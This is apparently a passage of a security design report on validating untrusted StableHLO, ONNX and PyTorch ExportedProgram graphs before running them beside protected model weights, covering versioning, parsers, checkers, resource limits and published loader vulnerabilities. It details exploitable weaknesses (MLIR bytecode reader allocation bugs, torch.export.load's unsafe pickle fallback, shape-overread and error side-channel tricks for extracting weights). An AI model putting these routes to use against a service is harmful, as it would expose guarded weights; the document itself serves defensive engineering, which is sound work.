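Any change that affects compatibility starts with a public proposal. OpenXLA then requires the contributor to raise the minor version number, write the conversions and add tests. For a new operator, one test must show that saving fails when the target version predates it. For a new form of an existing operator, a test must show that the downgrade works. The contributor also stores a binary file containing the test programs as written for the new version.

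These stored files cover all the operators in every version that OpenXLA supports. For each proposed code change, automated tests read every file and also write the same programs for every supported version. OpenXLA (2023) introduced the writing test, which compares new output for an old version with the stored file for that version.

The tests compare the text of programs without checking the numbers they compute, so they would catch a lost attribute but miss a change in how a compiler treats an attribute. OpenXLA's list of future work includes running the stored programs through its reference interpreter. Until that happens, a laboratory needs to run its own numerical tests before it moves to a new release.

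OpenXLA excludes four things from the promise that matter here:

- Numerical accuracy. Several operators have an accuracy that depends on the implementation, so an update to the service can change research results slightly. This affects reproducibility more than secrecy.
- Bug fixes. If a VHLO definition or a StableHLO check contradicts the specification, OpenXLA may correct it incompatibly. An operator can therefore change behaviour without a new version number, although only towards its written definition.
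- Features outside the specification, including unregistered attributes. A validator that already refuses these loses nothing.
- Files in any other form. The printed text of a StableHLO program has no guarantee, nor does the ordinary binary encoding of one. The service should accept only portable artifacts.

### ONNX numbers the file format and the operators separately

ONNX versions its IR, which covers the structure of graphs and files, separately from each operator set. The IR usually changes more slowly than the operator sets. A model can also have its own version number, but its author chooses the numbering convention, and the number is unrelated to the operator versions.

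ONNX identifies an operator by its domain, its name and its since_version, the number of the operator set that introduced that version of the operator. For example, if a company with the domain com.acme introduced FastConv in its third operator set, the identifier would be com.acme.FastConv:3. ONNX describes these definitions as immutable, so to change one, developers must publish a new version in a new operator set.

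The rule requires a new version when developers add an optional attribute, even if leaving the attribute out gives exactly the old behaviour. It also requires one when they accept another element type or support new behaviour under an unchanged list of inputs and attributes. Developers don't need a new version to clarify an ambiguous definition so that it matches what most implementations already do.

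ONNX illustrates the numbering with four imaginary operator sets. A prime marks a changed operator, and the last three columns give each operator's since_version:

| Operator set | Contains | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | A, B | 1 | 2 | – |
| 3 | A′, B, C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | B, C′ | – | 2 | 4 |

A node in an ONNX file identifies its operator only by name and domain. The name C refers to C:3 in a model that imports set 3 and C:4 in a model that imports set 4, so an allowlist of bare names would accept both. The validator has to look up the since_version and compare it along with the name and domain. The numbering also saves review work when the service moves from set 3 to set 4, because the reviewer has to study C again but not B, and can delete A.

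ONNX has a converter that moves models between operator set versions. Whoever changes an operator must write an adapter that upgrades the old form to the new one, but a downgrade adapter is optional. If a researcher's exporter produces a newer version than the service accepts, the converter may therefore be unable to downgrade the model. The usual fix is to export the model again for the older version.

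The release history shows how often a laboratory would face this:

| ONNX release | IR version | Default operator set |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 7 |
| 1.10.0 | 8 | 15 |
| 1.16.0 | 10 | 21 |
| 1.18.0 | 11 | 23 |
| 1.20.0 | 13 | 25 |
| 1.21.0 | 13 | 26 |
| 1.22.0 | 13 | 27 |
| 1.23.0 | 14 | 28 |

Since release 1.2, the operator-set number has been the middle part of the release number plus five. The last row comes from ONNX's *API Reference*. ONNX published the latest patch, 1.23.2, on October 6, 2026. The highest-numbered set in a release can still be a draft. Set 27 remained under development throughout the 1.22 releases, when the newest finished set was 26, so a laboratory should confirm that a set is final before reviewing it. ONNX also has a preview domain for experimental operators, such as FlexAttention, which it does not version.

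### Changes under an old ONNX number

ONNX developers have corrected released operators without giving them new version numbers. According to ONNX, release 1.19.1 fixed the definition of Attention-23 for grouped queries, a common way to save memory in language models, but the operator's since_version stayed at 23. A laboratory that had approved Attention-23 by reviewing its expansion into simpler operators would have approved a graph that the project later replaced.

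ONNX 1.21.0 changed integer division to drop the fraction, so −7 divided by 2 equals −3 rather than −4. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation branch that hosts ONNX, described the change as resolving a long-standing ambiguity. ONNX's rules allow such clarifications without a new version number.

Release 1.22.0 of ONNX corrected the order of the soft cap and the mask in Attention. The soft cap squeezes attention scores into a limited range, and the mask sets the scores of tokens the model should ignore to minus infinity. If the cap comes after the mask, it turns minus infinity into a finite number, and those tokens get a small weight. The same release swapped the meanings of two settings that control an optional Attention output. The release notes list the swap as a breaking change. They label several other changes "opset 27", but not the swap or the corrected order.

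None of these corrections gives an attacker an obvious route to the weights, but they show that an operator's since_version alone doesn't determine its behaviour. The laboratory should also record which ONNX release its reviewers read, and compare the definitions again whenever it updates the package.

### What ONNX Runtime and TensorRT accept

The ONNX standard doesn't guarantee compatibility for a fixed number of years, so the practical guarantee comes from the runtime. ONNX Runtime's *Versioning* document promises that every release will support operator sets back to version 7. NVIDIA's *ONNX Opset Guide* gives a range of 9 to 25 for TensorRT 11, the company's compiler for running models on its GPUs. ONNX has since reached operator set 28.

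A runtime can support an operator set without supporting every operator in it. NVIDIA warns that TensorRT does not fully support set 19 for all operators. According to ONNX Runtime's *Integration with ONNX rel-1.18.0*, the runtime adopted set 23 without its three new operators for language models: Attention, RMSNormalization and RotaryEmbedding. In May 2026, ONNX's *backend scoreboard* listed ONNX Runtime 1.25.1 as supporting 187 of 201 operators and passing 85 percent of the standard tests. GPU support can lag further. ONNX Runtime's GPU version of Transpose stopped at set 23 until version 1.26.0 extended it to set 25 that same month.

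Missing support only makes a job fail, but a runtime that accepts more than the standard allows is a security concern, because the validator and the runtime may then treat the same file differently. ONNX Runtime's *Integrate ONNX 1.22.0 (opset 27)* contains two examples. ONNX Runtime builds with a patched copy of ONNX that reverses the standard's deprecation of one form of GroupNormalization. It also used to accept a non-standard output shape for ConvTranspose, an operator that enlarges images. This shape could include the batch and channel sizes, as in [1, 1, 1, 14], where the standard allows only [1, 14]. ONNX Runtime now rejects the longer form when the number of input dimensions is known in advance, but still accepts it otherwise.

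In this case both forms give the same result, but it is still safer to build the validator from the runtime's patched copy of ONNX and then refuse whatever the official specification doesn't allow. By contrast, ONNX's guidance for software that reads its files cites the principle "be liberal in what you accept from others" and allows a runtime to try files that contain breaking changes.

By default, ONNX Runtime rejects models that import an unfinished operator set, but an environment variable can turn this check off. The service should lock that variable in its signed configuration to keep the check on, because the program contains the definitions of the unfinished operators even when the check is on.

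### ExportedProgram has version numbers but no guarantee

ExportedProgram's serialization schema lists the fields in a saved program. The file that defines it opens with a notice from PyTorch that "anything is subject to change and no guarantee is provided". The schema was at version 8.2 in PyTorch 2.6. Developers raise the major number (8) for breaking changes and the minor number (2) for compatible ones.

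The schema has changed often but not drastically. A later PyTorch installation, which a third party had posted online by July 2026, has schema version 8.20 and the same notice. The 18 minor versions in between added new kinds of arguments, including complex numbers and nested lists of tensors, and an optional name for each node. According to a comment, the name is optional so that older files still load. PyTorch's developers evidently try to keep old files readable, though they don't promise to.

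"Compatible" means only that a newer loader should be able to read older files. A loader written for 8.2 has no rule for a complex-number argument, and a validator written for 8.2 has none for guards_code, a later field holding a list of code strings, yet a file with either still has major version 8. The definitions imply that a loader should refuse a different major version and accept an older minor one, but PyTorch's documentation for torch.export.load doesn't state what it does in either case. The validator should therefore compare both numbers before PyTorch's loader runs and refuse any file that doesn't match exactly. It should also refuse fields it doesn't know.

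PyTorch versions the surrounding PT2 archive separately from the schema. The schema also has a field for the PyTorch release that wrote the file, and another that maps each operator library, such as aten, to a version number. Callers can pass torch.export.load the library versions they expect. A reviewer learns much less from one number for all of aten than from ONNX's since_version, because the aten number doesn't identify which operators changed.

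PyTorch's *torch.export API Reference* (2025) warns that saved files may not work in newer versions of PyTorch. It also marks parts of the Python interface as experimental and not backward-compatible, including the graph, the graph signature and the validate method. The documentation from September 2026, when PyTorch released version 2.14, still labels parts of the interface experimental. A validator written in Python that uses these objects may need changes after any update.

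PyTorch does promise compatibility for a related format, the PTE files used by ExecuTorch, its runtime for phones and embedded devices. PyTorch's *Runtime Compatibility Policy* states that a PTE file will load in at least the next major or minor release, so a file from version 1.2.0 will work in 1.3.0. That window is short compared with StableHLO's, but a laboratory can plan around it.

PyTorch moved from quarterly releases to one every two months in 2026. At that pace, a service that updates PyTorch once a year falls six releases behind. The practical solution is for researchers to keep a second environment with the service's exact PyTorch release and run the final export there. Models that need newer PyTorch features will have to wait for the service's next update.

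### Pinned versions and retained code

Pinning means that the service accepts only one version of the format, so the definitions that the reviewers approved stay in force. For StableHLO, the laboratory pins the target version, and reviewers can read the matching specification because OpenXLA keeps one for each release. For ONNX, it pins the IR version and the operator set. For ExportedProgram, it pins the exact PyTorch release and every version number in the file. The attacker writes the version numbers in a file, so the validator can use them to choose which rules to apply, but not as evidence that the file follows those rules.

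Backward compatibility over five years, however, requires StableHLO's library to keep every old VHLO operator from that window, along with the code that upgrades it. The maintainer who supported the longer windows said the drawback was an ever-growing set of VHLO operators, with conversions and tests that grow with it. This is routine maintenance for the OpenXLA project, but in a weight enclave the operators and conversions become part of the trusted code base. An attacker who can choose the file's version can also choose which of the old conversions to run, and will probably pick one that few people have used in years.

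ONNX's release notes show that such code does contain flaws. In 1.22.0, the developers fixed a possible out-of-bounds read in the code that infers shapes for recurrent networks in operator sets 1 to 6. Set 7 replaced those definitions in ONNX 1.2, 20 minor releases earlier. Release 1.21.0 fixed an out-of-bounds index in the version converter's adapters, and the next release added more bounds checks and hardened the converter against malformed input. The notes don't report that anyone exploited these flaws, but a service with a pinned version doesn't need to run the code that contained them.

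The service should therefore refuse other versions before any upgrade code runs, and preferably leave that code out of its build. Researchers with old files can convert them on a machine that holds no weights. Nobody has to trust the converter, because its output goes through the same validator as any other file. An attacker who exploited a flaw in it would control only a machine where their Python code could run anyway. The main drawback is the inconvenience of re-exporting some old experiments.

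For StableHLO, the simplest choice is to accept only files in the same version as the library the service runs. Accepted files then never need upgrading, so the five-year promise is irrelevant to the service. The service depends instead on the two-year promise, under which OpenXLA must keep the downgrade code that researchers run working. The accepted version changes with each library update. Reviewers can check the version log in StableHLO's source to see what each minor version changed.

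ONNX needs more care because an old form may still be current. Range, which produces evenly spaced numbers, kept its set 11 form through set 26. A laboratory that pins set 26 needs that form and can remove only forms that set 26 or an earlier set replaced. ONNX Runtime keeps those replaced forms to support sets back to 7, so removing them means maintaining a modified build.

Pinning also must not block security fixes. With ONNX, a laboratory can usually install a newer package and keep the same operator set, then check for corrections like those to Attention. With StableHLO, it can also update the library and keep the pinned version, which newer libraries can still read, if it keeps some upgrade code. ExportedProgram does not allow this in a comparable way, because PyTorch's own code largely defines its operators. If a fix appears only in a new PyTorch release, the laboratory has to copy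 it into its pinned release or review the operators again.

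## File formats and validation: what a checker must parse and what it can decide

Pinning a version determines which definitions apply to a file, but the validator must still parse bytes that an attacker controls. A short parser written for this job would be easier to trust than a framework's general loader. Reading ONNX files or the graph inside an ExportedProgram takes little code. Reading StableHLO files takes much more, but their graphs are easier to check afterwards.

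### StableHLO: MLIR bytecode

A StableHLO portable artifact uses MLIR bytecode, a binary format from LLVM, the compiler project that maintains MLIR. According to OpenXLA, LLVM's developers wanted the format to be fast to read and to produce small files. MLIR groups operations, types and attributes into dialects, such as VHLO.

As LLVM's *MLIR Bytecode Format* explains, a file begins with a four-byte marker, a version number and the name of the program that wrote it. The rest consists of sections, each with a length and a number for its kind. The standard reader, LLVM's *BytecodeReader.cpp*, recognizes nine kinds:

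| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| String | names and other text |
| Dialect | the dialects in use and the names of their operations |
| Dialect versions | a version record in the dialect's own encoding |
| Attribute and type | operator settings, tensor types, constants and debugging locations |
| Attribute and type offsets | the size and dialect of each of those entries |
| Properties | further operator settings |
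| IR | the operations and the connections between them |
| Resource | large blocks of data, strings and booleans |
| Resource offsets | the name, kind and size of each resource |

In the IR section, each operation has a number for its name, a byte that marks which other fields follow, and more numbers for its operands, result types and attributes. Operations such as while and reduce also contain regions, which are nested lists of operations. An independent parser could probably decode the section in a few hundred lines of code.

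Attributes and types are much harder to parse, because each dialect may define its own encoding for them. The general reader identifies only which dialect an entry belongs to and passes the bytes to that dialect's code. An independent parser would therefore have to reimplement VHLO's encoding and part of the encoding for MLIR's built-in dialect. In the discussion thread *[RFC] MLIR Bytecode*, developers described parts of the built-in dialect as inseparable from MLIR's basic notion of an operation. The built-in dialect's encoding has also lacked its own version number, which a March 2026 proposal, LLVM's *[mlir][bytecode] Add builtin dialect version*, would add.

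If a dialect defines no binary encoding for an attribute, MLIR's writer stores the attribute as text, and its reader calls the text parser. An attacker can therefore use a binary file to reach a second, larger parser. A flag marks every text entry, so the validator can refuse them all if the laboratory first confirms that its researchers' files don't need any.

The reader's source file has roughly 100,000 characters of C++, without the dialects' decoders or MLIR's core library. The code makes many sensible checks. It refuses duplicate top-level sections, indices outside a table and leftover bytes after an entry, and it limits recursion when attributes contain other attributes. But LLVM evidently wrote it for files from cooperating tools:

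- The reader allocates its string table from a count in the file before checking that the strings exist. At 16 bytes per table entry, a file of less than 100 bytes could make it request 64 GB.
- It subtracts one from each string's length to drop the terminator, without first checking for a length of zero.
- A file may specify the order in which MLIR lists the uses of a value. In one form of this list, the reader writes to positions taken from the file before it checks that the order is valid.
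- The reader skips external resources that it doesn't recognize and only prints a warning, so a file can carry data that nothing has examined.

The published description is not quite complete enough to write a replacement from. One edition omits the Properties section and a flag on each operation name that records whether the software that wrote the file had a definition of the operation. A later edition from LLVM includes the flag. A laboratory would have to work from the edition that matches its pinned bytecode version and check it against the source code.

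NVIDIA had simpler goals for the bytecode of Tile IR, its format for GPU programs. The goals listed in NVIDIA's *Binary Format* include a finite set of operations, a minimal set of types and manual inspection. A laboratory could define a similarly simple encoding for StableHLO's operators, but it would then have to maintain the converter from StableHLO.

### ExportedProgram: the PT2 archive

A PT2 archive is a zip file. In PyTorch 2.6 it contains the graph as JSON, and separate files for the parameters, constants and example inputs. The separate files use Python's pickle format, in which the data can name functions for the loading program to call.

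The service supplies the real weights, so a submission needs no parameters or example inputs. The researcher's tools can extract the JSON graph, turn any constants into ordinary inputs, and submit the graph alone. The service then needs neither pickle nor a zip reader. A zip reader would have to handle duplicate file names and small archives that expand to enormous sizes.

JSON parsers are small and widely available. The main ambiguity is a repeated key, for which some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so the validator should refuse any repeats. PyTorch's schema for the graph takes up fewer than 500 lines of Python in version 2.6. Each node has a target (the operator's name), named inputs, outputs and a metadata table. An input can take any of 25 forms, including a tensor, an integer, a list of booleans or a device. An independent parser is practical, but several fields need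 care:

- as_operator lets an argument hold the name of another operator. An allowlist that checks only each node's target would miss it.
- as_graph holds a nested graph, such as one branch of a cond, which needs the same checks.
- as_custom_obj refers to an object by the name of its class. The object's behaviour depends on installed code, so the validator should refuse it.
- expr_str holds a symbolic size as text, such as "s0 + s1". PyTorch passes this text to SymPy, an algebra library whose parser can evaluate Python code. An independent parser should accept only names, whole numbers and a few arithmetic signs.
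- strides and storage_offset describe how a tensor lies in memory. The validator should calculate them from the shape and refuse any file that gives different values.

PyTorch also omits arguments that the original call left at their defaults. The receiver fills them in from its own operator definitions, so the same file could mean different things under different PyTorch releases. The validator should write every default into its own copy of the graph.

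### ONNX: Protocol Buffers

An ONNX file is a single Protocol Buffers record that contains other records. Each field has a number, a wire type and a value, and the ONNX project publishes the schema that defines what each number means. A laboratory can generate a parser from that schema in most programming languages or write a small decoder by hand. Neither approach requires the ONNX library or a runtime.

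Protocol Buffers parsers normally skip or preserve unknown fields, and when a field that should occur once appears twice, they keep the last value or merge the two. The validator should reject files with either problem. It also has to enforce some of ONNX's own rules, because the encoding does not. For example, ONNX allows an attribute only one value, but the schema has a separate field for each kind of value, so a file can fill several of them.

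Attributes can contain graphs, which ONNX uses for the bodies of branches and loops. A nested graph can use names from the graphs around it, but the specification forbids its nodes from reusing a visible name for an output. The validator therefore needs a table of names for each level of nesting and a limit on depth. An empty name marks an optional input that the node omits.

A tensor's values may be stored in a separate file. The model then gives the file's path relative to its own location, and may add an offset, a length and a SHA-1 checksum. This feature exists largely because a Protocol Buffers message can't exceed 2 GB, far less than a large model's weights. Here the weights are already in the service, so submitted graphs will be far below that limit. The validator can therefore refuse every external file, so that nothing in a submission causes the service to open a path.

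ONNX is the easiest of the three formats to read independently:

| | StableHLO | ExportedProgram | ONNX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer encoding | MLIR bytecode | zip, with JSON and pickle inside | Protocol Buffers |
| Small independent parser | possible, but must reproduce VHLO's encoding | practical for the JSON graph alone | practical |
| Worst feature for a parser | attributes that fall back to text | pickled objects | external file paths |
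| What to require of submissions | no text entries or resources | only the JSON file | no external files or unknown fields |

### What the projects' own checkers verify

Each project has a checker that tests whether a graph is well formed, but passing that test is far from enough to show that a service should run the graph.

MLIR's verifier checks the general structure of a program, such as whether each value is defined before it is used, and then calls the checks for individual operations. StableHLO's checks cover most of the formulas in its specification. For instance, Fuchsia's copy of the source declares a verifier for iota, which fills a tensor with consecutive numbers, and requires iota's result to have a fixed shape. The verifier doesn't limit memory or loop counts.

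LLVM's reader lets each versioned dialect upgrade the program before the verifier runs, and it runs the verifier only if its configuration enables it. A service that uses this reader should confirm the setting in its signed configuration and not assume that a successfully parsed program is valid.

PyTorch's torch.export verifier checks that each node calls a recognized kind of operator, that values have metadata, and that the graph signature matches the graph's inputs and stored parameters. It accepts custom operators registered by the installed software, and it doesn't recalculate every shape from the operator's definition. The saved file also has a `verifiers` field, a list of names that is empty by default. The attacker writes this list, so the service has to ignore it and choose its own checks.

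The ONNX checker, onnx.checker, is a C++ program with a Python wrapper. It checks required fields, name and ordering rules, and each standard operator's attributes and number of inputs. It doesn't reject an operator from an unfamiliar domain unless the check_custom_domain option is set. The full_check option adds shape inference, which calculates the types and shapes of intermediate results. Inference can leave some shapes unknown, which ONNX permits.

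Researchers can use these tools to catch mistakes before submission. The service can also run them as a second check after the laboratory's own validator. Running them first would expose their code, which is larger than the validator's, to unfiltered files.

### The validator's steps

A validator for any of the formats can follow the same order. It refuses the job at the first failure.

1. Copy the file into private memory and check its size. The copy prevents the sender from changing the file after approval, which matters because LLVM's reader can use large constants directly from the file's buffer. A graph of 10,000 operations at 200 bytes each takes 2 MB, so a limit of a few megabytes would suit most experiments.
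2. Parse the file into a minimal structure with numbered values, operators, settings, types and shapes. Limit the number of nodes, the length of strings and the depth of nesting, and check every count against the remaining bytes before allocating memory. Discard names, comments and debugging locations.
3. Compare every version number with the pinned values. In a StableHLO file, the bytecode version must also match the StableHLO version.
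4. Look up every operator in the allowlist and check its settings. Refuse any setting without a rule. Repeat this inside nested graphs and for arguments that name operators.
5. Calculate each result's type and shape from the inputs, and compare them with the declared ones. Take the types and shapes of the weights from the service's own records.
6. Calculate an upper limit on memory and running time, including the number of times each loop can run.
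7. Check which values leave the graph, how large they are and where they go. New weights from a training step must go to protected storage.
8. Write a new file from the minimal structure and delete the original.

To estimate peak memory, the validator goes through the nodes in order, adding the size of each new result and subtracting the size of each tensor after its last use. The estimate is the largest total it reaches. The validator needs arithmetic that detects overflow, because a tensor with two dimensions of 4,294,967,296 has 2⁶⁴ elements, which wraps around to zero in a 64-bit integer. It can estimate computing time in the same pass, since multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. A compiler may rearrange the work or need extra space, so the service should also enforce a hard memory limit during execution.

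Output checks at this stage catch only simple violations, such as returning a weight matrix unchanged, and miss graphs that disguise the weights before returning them.

Steps 1 and 2 can run in a separate process with no weights, network access or files. This process sends only the minimal structure, in a fixed encoding that a few dozen lines of code can read, to a second process that performs the remaining steps. An attacker who takes over the parser can send any minimal structure, but the second process will still apply the allowlist and every limit. This separation also makes LLVM's reader a more reasonable choice for StableHLO, since its flaws would expose a process that holds no weights.

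### Why the original bytes should go no further

Many different files can represent the same graph. MLIR bytecode stores most numbers in one to nine bytes, and LLVM's reader accepts the number 5 in either the one-byte or the nine-byte form. ONNX fields can appear in different orders, and JSON allows extra spaces. An attacker can use this freedom to look for a file that the validator and the compiler read differently.

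Writing a new file removes the problem because the compiler receives only bytes that trusted code produced, in one standard form, without unknown fields or leftover data. It also receives no text from the attacker. Such text can cause trouble even when it doesn't affect the computation. For example, LLVM's reader adds the file's producer name to its error messages, so an attacker could write misleading lines into the service's logs.

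For StableHLO, the existing library can write the new file in the pinned version. OpenXLA's compatibility tests rely on the library to produce identical bytes for the same program, apart from the producer name and the locations. A participant in the *[RFC] MLIR Bytecode* thread reported success with such a test after setting a constant producer name and removing debugging information. The service can take the same two steps, then sign the result and use its hash to recognize graphs it has already approved. PyTorch and ONNX files also need a fixed field order and spacing, which a serializer of a few hundred lines of code can enforce.

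The new file doesn't have to use the format of the old one. A service could accept ONNX, which is easy to parse, and give the compiler StableHLO, which defines operators more exactly. The translator would then become part of the trusted code base, and small differences between operators could produce wrong results. For example, an index of −1 in ONNX's Gather selects the last element, but StableHLO's gather clamps it to 0 and selects the first, so the translator would have to convert negative indices. A laboratory could find such mistakes by running the same small graphs through ONNX's reference evaluator and StableHLO's interpreter and comparing the outputs.

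Re-serialization doesn't protect the compiler from a graph that is valid but unusual. The attacker still chooses the operators, their order and their shapes, and some combination may trigger a compiler bug.

### The example layer, step by step

The layer y = relu(xW + b) has one row of four inputs and three outputs. Before submission, the researcher's tools replace dot with dot_general in the StableHLO version and decompose linear in the ExportedProgram. The validator then finds the following:

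| | StableHLO | ExportedProgram | ONNX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | dot_general, add, constant, maximum | permute, addmm, relu | MatMul, Add, Relu |
| How the file identifies W | by position, with a separate record | by its target, linear.weight | by its input name |
| Shape of W | [4, 3] | [3, 4] | [4, 3] |
| Intermediate types | compare with the file | compare with the file | calculate for xw and z |
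| Data to discard | locations, producer name | node metadata, list of verifiers | graph name, documentation text |

For StableHLO, the parser produces this minimal structure, in which 17 and 18 are the service's own numbers for the two weight tensors:

```
v0  input 0                       f32[1,4]
v1  weight 17                     f32[4,3]
v2  weight 18                     f32[1,3]
v3  dot_general  v0, v1           f32[1,3]
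v4  add          v3, v2           f32[1,3]
v5  constant     0.0              f32[1,3]
v6  maximum      v4, v5           f32[1,3]
output v6
```

The version numbers match, and all four operators are on the allowlist. dot_general is set to combine the second axis of x with the first axis of W. Both axes have length 4, so the result must have shape [1, 3], as declared. The other three operators keep that shape. Each 32-bit number takes four bytes, so the inputs and weights occupy 76 bytes and the four results another 48. The job therefore needs 124 bytes even if the service frees nothing. The output takes 12 bytes of the researcher's quota.

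In the ExportedProgram, permute turns the [3, 4] weight matrix into a [4, 3] one for addmm. The bias has shape [3], so the validator needs ATen's broadcasting rule to confirm that it fits a [1, 3] result. In ONNX, MatMul's rule gives xw the shape [1, 3], and Add's broadcasting rule gives z the same shape.

The service needs its own records because a file can be internally consistent and still unsafe. Suppose the attacker declares W as f32[4,3000] and changes all the later shapes to match. An ordinary checker would accept the file, but the compiled program would read 12,000 numbers from a matrix that has only 12, taking the rest from adjacent memory. The validator rejects the file because weight 17 has shape [4, 3] in the service's records. If the attacker instead changes the last line to "output v1", every operator and shape is still correct, and only the output check stops the job.

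### Sizes that depend on the input

Fixed shapes give the validator exact sizes, but a laboratory may also want to accept dynamic ones, which each format describes differently.

In StableHLO, a type can mark a dimension as unknown, and an operator such as dynamic_iota can produce a result whose length the graph computes. In an ExportedProgram, a size can be an expression such as s0 + s1, and a separate table can set a minimum, a maximum or both for each symbol. The file can also include a hint, which is the value from the example that PyTorch traced, but the hint does not constrain the sizes of later inputs.

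ONNX lets a dimension be a number, a named variable or blank. A variable such as N has the same value everywhere in the model, including in nested graphs, so the validator can match sizes without knowing them. The format has no field for a dimension's maximum size. Even for the main inputs and outputs, a model needs to specify only the number of dimensions.

PyTorch's table is the most useful of these for a validator, which can use each symbol's maximum to calculate sizes and reject any symbol without one. For the other formats, the service would have to set its own limits. If inputs are limited to 8,192 tokens, a matrix of 16-bit attention scores has at most 8,192² entries and takes up to 134 MB per head. The service then checks the actual length when the researcher supplies the input, before execution starts.

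Some result sizes depend on computed values. The nonzero operator in ATen and its ONNX counterpart list the positions of all nonzero elements, so the length of the list isn't known until the operator runs. The validator can use the number of elements in the input as an upper limit. An operator that creates a tensor of any requested length has no such limit, so its size argument should be a constant. This rule is easy to apply and would affect few standard models.

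### Loops that may not end

StableHLO's `while` repeats its body until a condition function returns false, and the specification leaves the behaviour of an infinite loop undecided. PyTorch's `while_loop` has the same basic form. ONNX's `Loop` accepts a maximum number of iterations and a condition, but both are optional, and a loop with neither is endless according to the specification. ONNX also has `Scan`, which runs its body once for each slice of its input, so it always stops if its body does.

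A validator can't predict in general how many times a loop will run, because the condition may depend on the weights. It can recognize a common pattern in which a counter starts at a constant, increases by one on each iteration and ends the loop when it reaches another constant. Real programs often carry such counters alongside other state. OpenXLA's *random gamma shape float64*, a StableHLO test program, passes nine values through a while loop, and the first two are integers that start at zero.

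For text generation, the researcher wants the loop to stop early if the model emits a stop marker. The loop can continue only while the counter is below 500 and no marker has appeared. The validator needs to prove only that the counter always increases and that the loop can't continue past 500. For nested loops, the validator multiplies the limits, so two loops of 1,000 iterations each could run the inner body a million times.

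The service could also add the counter itself by rewriting each while loop with an extra integer and an extra condition. This removes the need to recognize patterns but adds a program transformation to the trusted code. Either way, the service still needs a time limit outside the graph, because an estimate of the iteration count doesn't limit how long each iteration takes.

### Indices outside a tensor

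An embedding layer uses each token ID as an index to look up a row of a weight matrix. These indices come from the input, so the validator can't check them when it approves the graph. If an index is too large, StableHLO's gather clamps it to the valid range, while ONNX treats it as an error. ATen's schemas don't specify what should happen, but PyTorch's usual kernels also stop with an error.

The validator can sometimes determine the range of the indices anyway. AWS's *NCC_EVRF056* documents an error from Amazon's compiler for its own AI chips, which rejects a gather whose indices are provably out of bounds. In the example, iota produces the numbers 0 to 9, and the gather uses them as indices into a dimension of size 3. The program would be valid under StableHLO's definition, and indices 3 to 9 would all select the last position. AWS treats it as a likely mistake, perhaps caused by an input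 longer than the model's maximum number of positions. A laboratory might also prefer the program to be rejected, since the repeated rows can spoil an experiment without any visible failure.

When the researcher supplies the indices directly, the service can compare each one with the dimension's size, n, before starting the job. This takes one pass over a list of integers, which is far less work than running a model. For indices that the graph computes, the service can insert operations that limit each one to the range from 0 to n − 1. This makes the memory access safe even if the kernel behind gather lacks its own check. For ATen and ONNX operators that permit negative indices, the service must convert those indices to their non-negative equivalents before limiting them, or the graph's results would change.

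If the service stops with an error when an index is out of range, an attacker can submit a graph that computes an index from a weight and learn something about that weight from whether the job fails. The attacker can then repeat this with different thresholds. Moving the index into range instead avoids this leak. If the service does stop a job, it should return the same message for every run-time failure and log the details only inside the enclave.

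## Reported vulnerabilities and maintainers' security policies

Most of the published flaws in these formats' loaders are in code that the validator described above would never run. The PyTorch flaws mainly involve pickled data, and the ONNX flaws involve paths to external files. Far fewer flaws have been published for StableHLO, but that is weak evidence of safety because LLVM's maintainers have not committed to treating malicious compiler input as a security problem.

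A publicly known flaw usually has a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue, and one or more CVSS scores, which rate its severity from 0 to 10.

### Pickled data in PT2 archives

CVE-2026-4538, published on March 22, 2026, concerns the loader for PT2 archives. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, PyTorch 2.10.0 deserializes these files unsafely and an exploit is public. PyTorch's developers had been told of the problem through a pull request but had not yet responded.

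*pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026) traces a vulnerability to torch.export.load, which gives callers no way to require safe loading. PyTorch has a restricted mode for reading pickled files, called weights_only, which permits only the functions and classes needed for tensors and some other simple types. However, torch.export.load uses unrestricted pickle, which can run arbitrary code, if a setting inside the archive requests it for the weights or if an earlier attempt to read the data raises an exception. An attacker who writes the file controls the setting and can cause the exception.

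PyTorch 2.6 made restricted mode the default for torch.load to improve security. The export loader explicitly turns this mode off, so the new default does not affect it.

Publishers of vulnerability data disagree about the severity. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) has a higher score than OSV's record, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4538* lists Red Hat's own score beside one from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database:

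| Source of the score | CVSS version | Score | Assumed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV | 4.0 | 1.9 | low |
| Lutra Security | 4.0 | 4.8 | low |
| Red Hat | 3.1 | 5.3 | low |
| NVD | 3.1 | 7.8 | high |

OSV's score is probably lower than Lutra Security's because it reflects that the public exploit is only a proof of concept. All four scores are for an attacker who already has limited access to the machine, so none fits a service that accepts files from untrusted code by design. If the process that loads the file also holds the weights, a successful attack exposes all the weights, so a laboratory should treat this flaw as critical whatever the published score.

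OSV's record, last modified in July 2026, lists no fixed version. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* lists the flaw as unfixed and as a minor issue. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 on September 2. The announcement's section on compilation and export describes several new features but no change to how torch.export.load uses pickle. The release contains 2,995 commits, so the announcement could have omitted a fix. A laboratory should assume that the flaw remains until it has checked the loader's source code in the release it uses.

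A laboratory that has to use PyTorch's loader could set the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this makes every call to torch.load use restricted mode, even if the calling code requests otherwise. The setting should block both routes, although some legitimate archives would fail to load. The laboratory would need to test it on the PyTorch release it uses, and would still depend on restricted mode being sound.

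### Flaws in restricted loading

Restricted mode has had at least two serious flaws. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) describes one from April 2025, CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file run code even in restricted mode. Ji'an Zhou discovered the flaw, which affected every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6.0.

The flaw was in how torch.load handled TorchScript, an older PyTorch format for saving a model as a program, and not in pickle. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025) summarizes a talk that Zhou and a colleague from Alibaba Cloud gave at the Black Hat security conference. When torch.load received a TorchScript file, it handled it through a separate code path, where the program could use more than 2,000 built-in operators. One of them, save, could write arbitrary files, and another, from_file, could read them.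 The researchers confirmed that the flaw allowed code execution in vLLM, which serves language models, and in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

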